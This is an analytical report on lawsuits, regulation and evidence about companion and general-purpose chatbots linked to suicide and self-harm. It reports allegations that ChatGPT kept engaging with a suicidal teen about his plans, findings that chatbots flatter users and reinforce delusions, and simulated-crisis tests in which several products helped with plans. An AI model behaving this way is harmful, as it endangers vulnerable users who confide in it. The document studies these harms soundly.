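OpenAI's main defence in the Raine case is that ChatGPT didn't cause Adam's death, because he had been having suicidal thoughts for years. This argument could persuade a jury. But an earlier illness doesn't automatically excuse a company that made it worse, any more than a patient's weak heart excuses a careless surgeon. Adam's history may also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, because he told ChatGPT about that history and OpenAI's software allegedly flagged hundreds of his messages.

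ChatGPT's many suggestions that he seek help have a similar weakness as a defence. They are evidence that OpenAI tried to protect him, but they also suggest that ChatGPT could detect that he was in danger, and a jury might ask why it kept talking to him about suicide.

OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from getting around its safeguards. Companies need some protection from deliberate misuse, but the argument is weaker when the misuse is predictable, and OpenAI knew that many teenagers used ChatGPT. Contracts with children are also easier to undo. Garcia disaffirmed (cancelled) any contract that her son had made with Character.AI as a minor, and Conway let her proceed with a claim to recover what the company had gained from him.

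Free speech could become the most powerful defence, because a company that won on it might end a case before anyone examined its internal documents. Plaintiffs can cite Conway's ruling against that defence for now, but a higher court could easily disagree.

Another possible defence is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Stan writes that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, but Conway's order doesn't discuss it. The defence also seems a poor fit for generative chatbots, because they compose their own replies.

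### What lawsuits can reveal about the early judgments

Trials can help anyone studying the early judgments that conversational AI was low-stakes, because lawyers can force a company to hand over emails, test results and risk assessments that it would never publish. These documents could show whether staff sincerely believed that chatbots were low-risk or had warned of harm and been overruled.

Garcia's allegations before the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida go back to 2021, when Character.AI's two founders were working at Google on LaMDA, a chatbot that could hold open-ended conversations. They wanted to release it to the public. Google allegedly refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and employees warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to the chatbot's words. The founders left that November and launched Character.AI within about a year.

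If this account is accurate, at least one large company had considered the risk of open-ended chatbots before 2022 and decided not to take it. This would weaken the claim that nobody in the industry saw a problem, but it would not show that anyone at Google predicted a suicide. A worry about users reading too much into text is much milder, and "safety and fairness" could have referred mostly to offensive replies.

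A verdict would also settle a narrower question than whether the early judgments were right. A harm can be legally foreseeable and still be rare enough that someone in 2021 could reasonably have called the risk small. A jury would not have to estimate how often the harm occurs, and it would know from the start that someone had died, which can make the death seem more predictable than it was.

We can learn even less from the settlements. Suppose a company thinks it has a 10% chance of losing $50 million at trial, and the trial would cost $3 million. On average, it would save money by settling for anything under $8 million, even though it expects to win. Families have their own reasons to settle, such as avoiding years of argument over a child's private messages.

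Settling can also change what people say in public. After the January agreement, the law firm that had accused Character.AI of contributing to children's deaths joined the company in a statement praising its "innovative and decisive steps" on safety, according to AEI. The firm may have meant it, since Character.AI had by then barred under-18s from open-ended chats. The settlement also meant that no trial tested Garcia's allegations about Google's warnings in 2021.

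## How have regulators responded?

In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring little more of most chatbots than a notice that the user was talking to a machine. California went much further for children in September 2026, when its governor signed a law on companion chatbots. The law sets default limits on how long a child can talk to a chatbot and what the chatbot can remember about the child, and it restricts how much the chatbot can flatter them.

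Most of the new rules come from American states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, though far fewer became law. In *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots*, Moen (2026) found 18 state laws by 25 October, none of which had been in force eighteen months earlier. Congress has passed no equivalent law.

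### Telling users they are talking to a machine

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of a conversation, but no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours as the conversation continues.

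A reminder every three hours would probably have made little difference in the best-known cases. Sewell Setzer's app already had a notice above every chat. Adam Raine allegedly spent nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, so he would have seen one reminder a day, and only if he spent those hours in one sitting. A reminder could even hurt someone who feels that the chatbot is their only friend.

The law may not have covered ChatGPT. It applies to systems designed to simulate a human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts products "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers a homework assistant, even if a teenager confides in it every night.

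California's definition is broader. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike replies and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs". Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how it is marketed, it probably includes some general-purpose assistants, as Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law*. But SB 243 requires a notice only where a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human, or where the operator knows the user is a minor.

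*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws in 12 states. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All 12 require disclosure. Washington also requires companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, which several other states require only for minors.

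### Responding to suicidal users

All 12 states also require a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to anyone without a protocol for preventing harmful content about suicide. The protocol must include referrals to a crisis service for suicidal users, and operators must publish its details.

Requiring chatbots to refer users to help is a sensible minimum, and Character.AI had no pop-up that did this when Setzer died. But OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, and each of those referrals would have satisfied a law that only requires referrals.

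Newer laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require extra steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, as Tobey and colleagues report, and Oregon requires companies to base those steps on clinical best practice.

California's new law for children, SB 1119, is known as Adam's Law, apparently after Adam Raine. If an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, so it can comply without telling the parents (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

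There are reasons to leave companies that choice. A teenager who expects the chatbot to report them may stop mentioning suicide or switch to one that doesn't report. Some children are also in danger from their parents, so the law makes an exception where notifying a parent could put the child at risk of serious harm.

If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of their conversations with its AI, it must also notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Families have often found such conversations by chance, so this rule could bring more cases to light.

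China's internet regulator went further in draft rules for humanlike AI services, published in December 2025. When a user expressed an intention to die by suicide, the draft required a human to take over the conversation and notify the user's guardian or emergency contact. This would stop chatbots from just repeating a hotline number, but companies would need many trained staff and have to read some very private conversations.

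### Age checks and limits for minors

Italy acted before any death linked to a chatbot had received wide attention. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data because, it said, the app had no real age check and posed risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025. Existing data protection rules allowed the authority to act without a law about AI or proof that anyone had died.

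Adam's Law is the most detailed of the new American laws on minors. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that, for apps, the phone's operating system will collect the user's age and send the developer an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. For websites, companies will have to follow state regulations due by the end of 2026. The proposed regulations allow methods such as facial age estimation and identity documents, but not simply asking users how old they are.

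From July 2027, children's accounts will start with these settings:

- a limit of one hour per session and two hours per day
- no push notifications
- no use of past conversations in new ones, with some exceptions for safety and for users aged 16 and over

Only a parent can change these settings. A parent can also block access entirely for a child under 16.

Adam Raine would have hit the two-hour limit in the spring of 2025. But parents who see ChatGPT as a study tool, as his did, might well agree to raise it. The limit also applies to each company separately, so a child could use ChatGPT for two hours and then Gemini for another two.

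On 1 January 2027, the law repeals the parts of SB 243 that protect users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Their replacements don't start until 1 July, so for six months California's companion chatbot laws will apparently protect children less than they do now.

Colorado and Georgia require companies to make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, though in Georgia those efforts need only be proportionate to the risk of sexual content. Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This test is very hard to meet because a generative chatbot can produce almost any text. California's governor vetoed a similar bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because it could have led to a total ban on minors using these chatbots. Arizona's governor vetoed a companion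 chatbot bill in 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Since March 2026, industry codes registered by Australia's online safety regulator have required companion chatbots to keep sexual content and encouragement of self-harm away from children. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban companion chatbots for minors.

Several companies restricted minors' use of their chatbots before these laws required it. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

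The main drawback of age checks is the loss of privacy. A company can't identify the children without checking adults too, and adults may not want a record linking their identity to conversations about their marriage or mental health. To limit this problem, New York's new law for minors requires companies to offer more than one way to check age, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must also usually delete the data immediately. This should help, although people will have to trust companies to follow the rule.

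### Flattery, attachment and memory

New York's governor signed that law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), companies can't offer 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature to minors, or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. The list includes encouraging suicide and producing sexual content, as one would expect. It also includes several things that make a chatbot pleasant to talk to:

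- suggesting that it is human, is alive or has feelings
- implying that it has a personal relationship with the user
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- giving "personal opinions" or making emotional appeals

A state has now passed a law addressing a version of the problem Dinan and colleagues warned about with agreeable chatbots. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation.

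The hard part will be deciding what counts as sycophancy, which the law doesn't define. A chatbot can presumably praise a child's good essay, but it's less clear whether it can praise a mediocre one if the child is close to giving up on school. California's version is easier to comply with, because it prohibits only "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" and requires companies to take reasonable measures against it, not to prevent every instance.

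New York's rule on memory could backfire. It prohibits a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal life that it learned more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. This should make it harder for a chatbot to pose as an old friend. But if a 15-year-old mentions suicide on Monday and asks a strange question about medicine on Tuesday, a chatbot that can use Monday's conversation is better able to recognize the danger. New York's text lacks the exception that California's law makes for information needed to keep a child safe.

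The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* makes a broader objection to an earlier version of the bill, arguing that its overbroad definitions would take useful educational and research tools away from minors. The signed law covers nearly any generative chatbot with "ongoing, adaptive responses", and exempts a research tool only if it can't discuss anything else. On a plain reading, the law seems to cover assistants like ChatGPT, which can discuss almost anything, but Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that no regulator or court has yet settled the question.

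New York's 2025 law may not cover general-purpose assistants, which several teenagers had confided in before they died. The 2026 law, by contrast, may cover so many products that some companies exclude minors instead of redesigning their products.

Washington's law focuses more narrowly on "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, these include imitating romance and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. These techniques are easier to recognise than flattery, and few people would defend them.

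### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois has restricted AI therapy since August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional can use AI for scheduling and notes but can't let it talk to clients therapeutically, make treatment decisions independently or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

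The Illinois law exempts self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy. The exemption doesn't cover a product advertised as an "AI therapist", but it probably does cover a general-purpose assistant that is never presented as a therapist, even if thousands of people in Illinois use it as one. The law therefore protects people from false claims about qualifications, but does much less for someone like the 29-year-old woman who talked for months to a ChatGPT persona called Harry.

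A law like Illinois's may also discourage the more careful products. A scripted chatbot that teaches therapy techniques, such as Woebot, is more exposed to this kind of law than one that offers friendship. (Woebot had already closed its app when the Illinois law took effect.) Someone who can't afford a therapist and can't use a support chatbot may turn to a general-purpose assistant with fewer safeguards.

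Moen lists similar laws in Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Vermont, Tennessee and Utah. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) leaves out Utah and adds Colorado and Maine. The lists differ partly over what counts as a ban, since Tennessee's law only prohibits advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional.

Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. Companies can't sell what users tell the chatbots or use it to target advertising. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a legal defence against claims that it broke the rules. This approach seems a better fit for the evidence that support chatbots help a little, though it relies on the state to notice a bad policy. California's governor vetoed the state's AI therapy bill in 2026 (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026).

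### Reports and audits

Outsiders have had very little data on how often people in crisis use chatbots. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without first accusing anyone of breaking the law.

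From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use. The office will publish the data, but operators don't have to report how many users they have or what happened after a referral. If one company reports 10,000 referrals and another 100,000, the second may have more users, more users in crisis or a more sensitive detector.

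Adam's Law requires a company to assess the risks to children, and take reasonable steps to reduce them, before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot to children. The company must also pay for an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The public sees only a summary, but the attorney general can obtain the full report if there is cause.

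Companies with annual revenue under $500 million don't need an audit until 2032. This spares start-ups a large bill, but small companies can still do harm. Character.AI's revenue peaked at about $64 million a year, so it would have been exempt.

### Penalties and the right to sue

| Law | Starts | Maximum public penalty | Can users sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | August 2025 | $10,000 per violation | No |
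| New York companion law | November 2025 | $15,000 per day | No |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | None specified | Yes, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York law for minors | January 2027 | $25,000 per violation | No |
| California Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | Yes, for actual harm to a child |

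Some of these penalties are small for a large company. A company that broke New York's companion law every day for a year would owe at most about $5.5 million. Under Adam's Law, by contrast, a negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost up to $500 million.

The right to sue matters most when a state has few lawyers to spare or little interest in a case. It also makes a family's case somewhat simpler, because parents in California can cite a law that requires a suicide protocol rather than having to persuade a jury that a careful company would have had one. They still have to prove that the lack of a protocol caused the harm, and under Adam's Law emotional harm counts only if it is serious distress. New York's bill for minors originally let injured users sue for punitive damages, Bot Mutiny notes, but the signed version leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

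Companies may challenge some of these laws on free-speech grounds. New York's ban on chatbots giving minors their "personal opinions" looks especially vulnerable because it restricts what a chatbot can say. Judge Conway's ruling in the Setzer case left open whether the First Amendment protects such output. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography websites to check users' ages, but it's much less clear that a state can require the same of chatbots that also help with schoolwork.

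The federal government could also override the states. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) writes that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. But the law firm FKKS (2026) reported in the spring that the federal task force set up to challenge state AI laws had taken no visible action, and it advised against counting on a uniform national standard. Child safety also has support in both parties. California's Senate passed Adam's Law 39 to 0, and even the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed an earlier draft, calls the bill "an important step in the right direction" in *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026).

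### Three kinds of chatbot under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, still places most companion chatbots in the limited-risk tier. Since August 2026, their makers have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The maker of an app advertised as an AI girlfriend may therefore not have to tell users this.

The Act's bans could offer more protection. Since February 2025, they have prohibited companies from using AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways that distort their behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The bans might cover a companion chatbot that pressured a depressed teenager not to log off. But the Act doesn't list loneliness as a vulnerability, and a regulator would have to show both that the chatbot distorted the user's behaviour and that it was reasonably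 likely to cause significant harm.

A therapy chatbot counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. Its maker must then manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. A wellness chatbot that avoids medical claims can usually stay out of this category, as it could under the 2021 proposal.

Companies that provide general-purpose assistants must give the same notice as those that provide companions. The companies that make the underlying models have separate duties. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms. These could in principle include widespread emotional dependence, but regulators have focused more on risks such as weapons and cyberattacks.

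Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that EU negotiators reached a political agreement in spring 2026 to amend the Act. The amendments postpone the high-risk rules. For medical devices, including the therapy chatbots that the EU classes as high-risk, the start date moves from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendments keep the duty to disclose chatbots and don't move companion chatbots to a stricter tier.

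The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, might do more to regulate AI companionship. The Commission has consulted on addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation, and rules on any of these could apply to a chatbot that pressures users to stay. The European Parliament has also called for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent, but its call is not legally binding.

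Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly covers search engines and services where people see what other users post, so a chatbot that talks privately to one person could fall outside it. In February 2026 the government promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content, including content that encourages suicide.

### Have the changes protected anyone?

There seems to be no published evidence yet that any of these laws has reduced deaths or injuries. Most have not taken effect, and California's first reports are months away.

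Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s should be more informative, because it affected many teenagers at once. But a drop in its teenage users wouldn't show that teenagers were safer. Some may have gone back to their friends, while others may have lied about their age or moved to an app with weaker safeguards. To find out, researchers would have to follow the affected teenagers, including those who had found the characters helpful.

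Mathias Habib's death shows that OpenAI's parental controls and age estimation don't prevent every case, but it can't show how many they do prevent.

An earlier change at Replika is a reason to be careful about sudden restrictions. In February 2023, the month of the Italian order, the company removed erotic role play from the app. Many adult users wrote that their companion had turned cold overnight, and described something like grief. Moderators of a large user forum posted links to suicide prevention services. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month. Character.AI gave its teenage users about four weeks' notice before the ban and reduced their daily chat time in stages.

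## Did the chatbots cause the harm, and how do they affect most users?

Nobody knows whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides. Lawmakers have mostly reacted to individual cases, in which chatbots allegedly wrote terrible things to people who later died. But so many people now use chatbots that thousands of users would die by suicide each month even if chatbots had no effect. Trials and surveys suggest chatbots make some users feel better, but these studies are much too small and short to show an effect on deaths.

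### Would the person have died without the chatbot?

In the ordinary sense, a chatbot caused a death if the person would not have died without it. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean rerunning the person's life without the chatbot.

It's also unclear what "without it" means. A teenager with no access to ChatGPT might have confided in a friend, searched the web or told nobody, and ChatGPT could be a worse confidant than a good friend but better than nobody. Families often compare what happened with what might have happened if the same chatbot had urged their child to tell a parent.

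Chat logs are the best evidence in a single case because they show what the chatbot wrote and in what order. Adam Raine's family alleges that he wanted to leave out a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and stop him, and that the chatbot asked him not to. If so, the reply could easily have mattered, but the log can't show what he would have done after a better one.

Companies often point out that the person who died was already suicidal. That makes it more likely, but far from certain, that they would have died anyway. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years.

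Suppose that 35 of 1,000 people at high risk would die within two years without a chatbot, and that a badly designed chatbot raises this to 42 and saves nobody. If R₀ is the risk without the chatbot and R₁ the risk with it, the share of the deaths that the chatbot caused is:

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁ = (42 − 35) / 42 = 1/6

All 42 families might find disturbing conversations on a phone. Without the chatbot, only seven of the deaths would have been avoided, and nobody could tell which seven.

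A suicide that surprises everyone is also weak evidence that a chatbot caused it. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. If trained staff miss the risk this often, parents who noticed nothing wrong can't conclude that their child was well before using the chatbot.

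### How many users would die by suicide anyway?

The base rate is how often something happens in a population whatever the factor being studied. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 8.9 people in every 100,000 died by suicide in 2021, the latest year with data, according to UN News (2025). ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025. If they died at the global rate and ChatGPT had no effect on them, the number of deaths would be:

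850,000,000 × 8.9/100,000 ≈ 75,650 a year, or about 1,450 a week

The number of users has grown since then. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, which would mean about 2,050 deaths a week.

These are rough estimates, because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. The global rate includes young children, who very rarely die by suicide and seldom use ChatGPT, so the rate among users could be higher. Suicide rates also vary by region, from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa. For 850 million people, those two rates give about 650 to 1,900 deaths a week.

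The death statistics are uncertain too. WHO has to model suicide rates for 97 of the 183 member states with estimates because their death records aren't good enough, according to its *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*. Those countries account for about 61% of the world's suicides. Officials also record some suicides as accidents or as deaths of unknown cause.

Sam Altman calculated his estimate of 1,500 a week in essentially the same way. In his September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, said that about 10% of the world was talking to ChatGPT, and multiplied the two, adding "assuming this is right". WHO's total of 727,000 suicides in 2021 would give about 1,400 a week.

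Altman then said of these people, "They probably talked about it." This is a guess that the multiplication doesn't support. The multiplication estimates only how many of them used ChatGPT, and it would give the same figure for a weather app used by a tenth of the world. Some of the 1,500 will have told ChatGPT everything, while others will have used it only for unrelated tasks, such as finding a recipe.

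Roughly 1,500 users a week would therefore die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on their risk, but the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by 10%, the number of deaths would change by about 145 a week, which is too small to detect when the estimate ranges from 650 to 1,900. Nobody has counted how many ChatGPT users die by suicide, so there is also no actual total to compare with the estimate.

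The publicly known cases can't settle this either. There are at least 20, far fewer than the 75,650 deaths expected in one year, but there are probably many others that aren't publicly known. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a raw count of incidents doesn't separate how often people report harm, how many people use the product and how often it hurts them.

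### A million suicidal conversations a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time.

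To get the figure, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, checked its definitions with outside experts and used a detection system to look for matches in real user conversations. The company calls the result an initial analysis that may change materially as its methods improve.

Rare events are hard to count this way. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are planning suicide and that the system detects 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, that adds about 700 people, for a total of 1,500 per million, or 0.15%. Nearly half of the flagged users would not be suicidal. These error rates are invented. OpenAI doesn't give the real ones in its post, but it says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of the true cases.

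The estimate also misses people. It counts users who were explicit, and someone who only hints at suicide may not appear in it.

Even a perfect count would not show what caused users' suicidal thoughts. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a whole year and includes thoughts as well as plans, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's. But it suggests that any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal.

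The 0.15% figure also doesn't show what happened after the conversations. At the base rate, roughly 1,400 users would be expected to die by suicide in a week. Even if all of them were among the 1.2 million, more than 99.8% of that group would survive the week. Some of the same people presumably appear week after week, so multiplying the weekly count by 52 would not give the number of suicidal users in a year.

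According to estimates in the same post, 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one of these groups.

The number is most useful as a measure of how many people at risk of suicide use ChatGPT. If 1.2 million people a week tell it that they may be planning suicide, the quality of its replies matters a lot, whatever caused their distress.

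### What users and doctors report

Many users believe chatbots have helped them through a crisis. In Maples and colleagues' survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 (3%) said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. Altman told Carlson that hearing about "all the lives that were saved" by ChatGPT was one of the most gratifying parts of his job.

These reports deserve to be taken seriously, because someone who was about to attempt suicide is in a better position than anyone else to say what changed their mind. But Maples and colleagues surveyed only people who had used Replika for over a month, so they missed anyone who found it upsetting and quit in the first week, as well as anyone who had died. People who believe that a chatbot saved them may also be wrong about what would have happened otherwise, just as grieving relatives may be.

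A British survey asked about harm as well as benefit. In late 2025, the charity Mental Health UK polled a representative sample of 2,000 adults, according to Peart and colleagues. About 740 of them (37%) had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Their answers were mixed:

| Reported experience | Share of these users |
|---|---|
| Found chatbots beneficial | 66% |
| Avoided a potential mental health crisis with a chatbot's help | 20% |
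| Received harmful information about suicide | 11% |
| Had thoughts of self-harm or suicide that a chatbot triggered | 9% |

The 20% and the 9% are both large, but subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether chatbots do more good than harm. A "potential mental health crisis" could be anything from a panic attack to a suicide attempt, and a passing thought of self-harm is not the opposite of either. The poll does make it hard to argue that bad experiences are limited to a few people with unusual histories. Two thirds of these users had turned to a general-purpose assistant, not a mental health app.

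Health records have a different weakness, which is that they probably undercount cases of harm from chatbots. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, psychiatric researchers in Denmark, searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose notes suggested that using a chatbot may have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. This is fewer than one in a thousand, but doctors who never ask about chatbots will rarely mention them in their notes.

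The records also can't show which came first, the illness or the heavy use. To find out, researchers would need to know how much each patient used chatbots before the first symptoms, and to compare these patients with similar ones who didn't use chatbots.

### What happens in randomised trials

A randomised trial can better isolate the chatbot's effect, because chance decides who gets to use it. Large enough groups should be alike in every other way, so if they differ at the end, the chatbot is probably the cause.

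The best-known trial of a generative support chatbot tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth College researchers. Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, and the improvement was about 0.85 standard deviations greater than in the waiting-list group. Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues had found a difference of 0.55 standard deviations when they pooled four older trials, mostly of simpler chatbots.

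This is an impressive result, but the comparison probably makes Therabot look more effective than it is. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while those with a new app may expect to feel better. A fairer test would give the waiting-list group an alternative, such as a self-help book.

Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations, a protection that ChatGPT's users lack. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial is good evidence for a carefully built, monitored support chatbot, but much weaker evidence for a general-purpose assistant that a teenager uses alone.

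In a larger trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, on personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People who chose to use it more each day reported being lonelier and socialising less.

This finding is a correlation, because the trial randomly assigned how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about, but not how long they talked. Lonely people may have wanted to talk more. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether four weeks with it is better or worse than four weeks without it.

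Experiments with a comparison group are more favorable to chatbots, at least in the short run. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching online videos did. In one experiment, the relief recurred over a week of daily conversations. These findings don't answer Sherry Turkle's worry about human friendships, because someone could feel less lonely after every conversation and still have fewer friends by the end of the year.

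A further experiment, a three-week study of 1,364 American adults described by Peart and colleagues, shows how that might start. Those given a deliberately sycophantic assistant ended up nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The study measured what people said they would do, and its assistant was unusually flattering, but ordinary models flatter people too. Peart and colleagues also cite a comparison of 11 widely used models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, including when users described deceiving someone.

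None of these trials could have detected an effect on suicide. At the global rate, researchers would expect 0.007 suicides in a four-week trial with 981 people, or about one suicide in every 150 such trials.

Trials also tend to leave out the people most likely to come to harm. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2023) reviewed 23 studies of apps, online programs and virtual reality treatments that had addressed safety in some way. Eight of them neither assessed nor collected any safety data, and researchers limited risk mainly by excluding high-risk groups. Excluding these groups is ethically sensible in a trial, but suicidal people can still download apps from an app store.

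According to the review, about 12% of people get worse during digital treatments, which is similar to the rate in face-to-face therapy. The same rate among depressed ChatGPT users would therefore not show that the chatbot is worse than a therapist.

### Simulated users in crisis

Because researchers can't ethically send suicidal people to an untested chatbot, they increasingly use simulated ones. In the largest 2026 comparison of commercial products in a suicidal crisis, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, had a language model play six characters, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow. Each character either had thoughts of suicide or was actively planning it, and talked to each chatbot for 20 turns. (A turn is one message from the user and one reply.)

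A second language model then read the 960 conversations and flagged harmful behaviour in the replies, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs, taking the place of professional care or helping with a plan. One reply could receive several flags.

| Product | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
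| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be chance, but the gap between the last two products could be chance, since each had only 120 conversations. Both companion chatbots did badly, and so did one general-purpose assistant, Grok.

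Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them. When the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, the share of Grok's conversations with five or more flags rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's share fell from 23% to 10%. A developer who tests only whether a chatbot recognises suicidal users could therefore approve a dangerous one.

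These percentages are based on flags assigned by another language model, GPT-5.4, and don't measure injuries. Six human experts reviewed the definitions of the flags, but GPT-5.4 might favor GPT-5.5 because OpenAI made both. The characters spoke like people in Singapore, sometimes in a local variety of English that some models may have misinterpreted. Two of the characters were teenagers, whom Character.AI had already barred from open-ended chats. Companies change their products often, so the results describe only the versions available between May and July 2026.

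Real users may be much less direct, so Peart and colleagues tested what happens when signs of distress come up in passing. They wrote a conversation of everyday requests, such as help with a message to a friend or ideas for cooking with pasta and an egg. Across nine versions, the user let slip five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. No single sign was meant to amount to a crisis, but together they were worrying. Three experienced mental health support workers decided how a good assistant should respond, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside.

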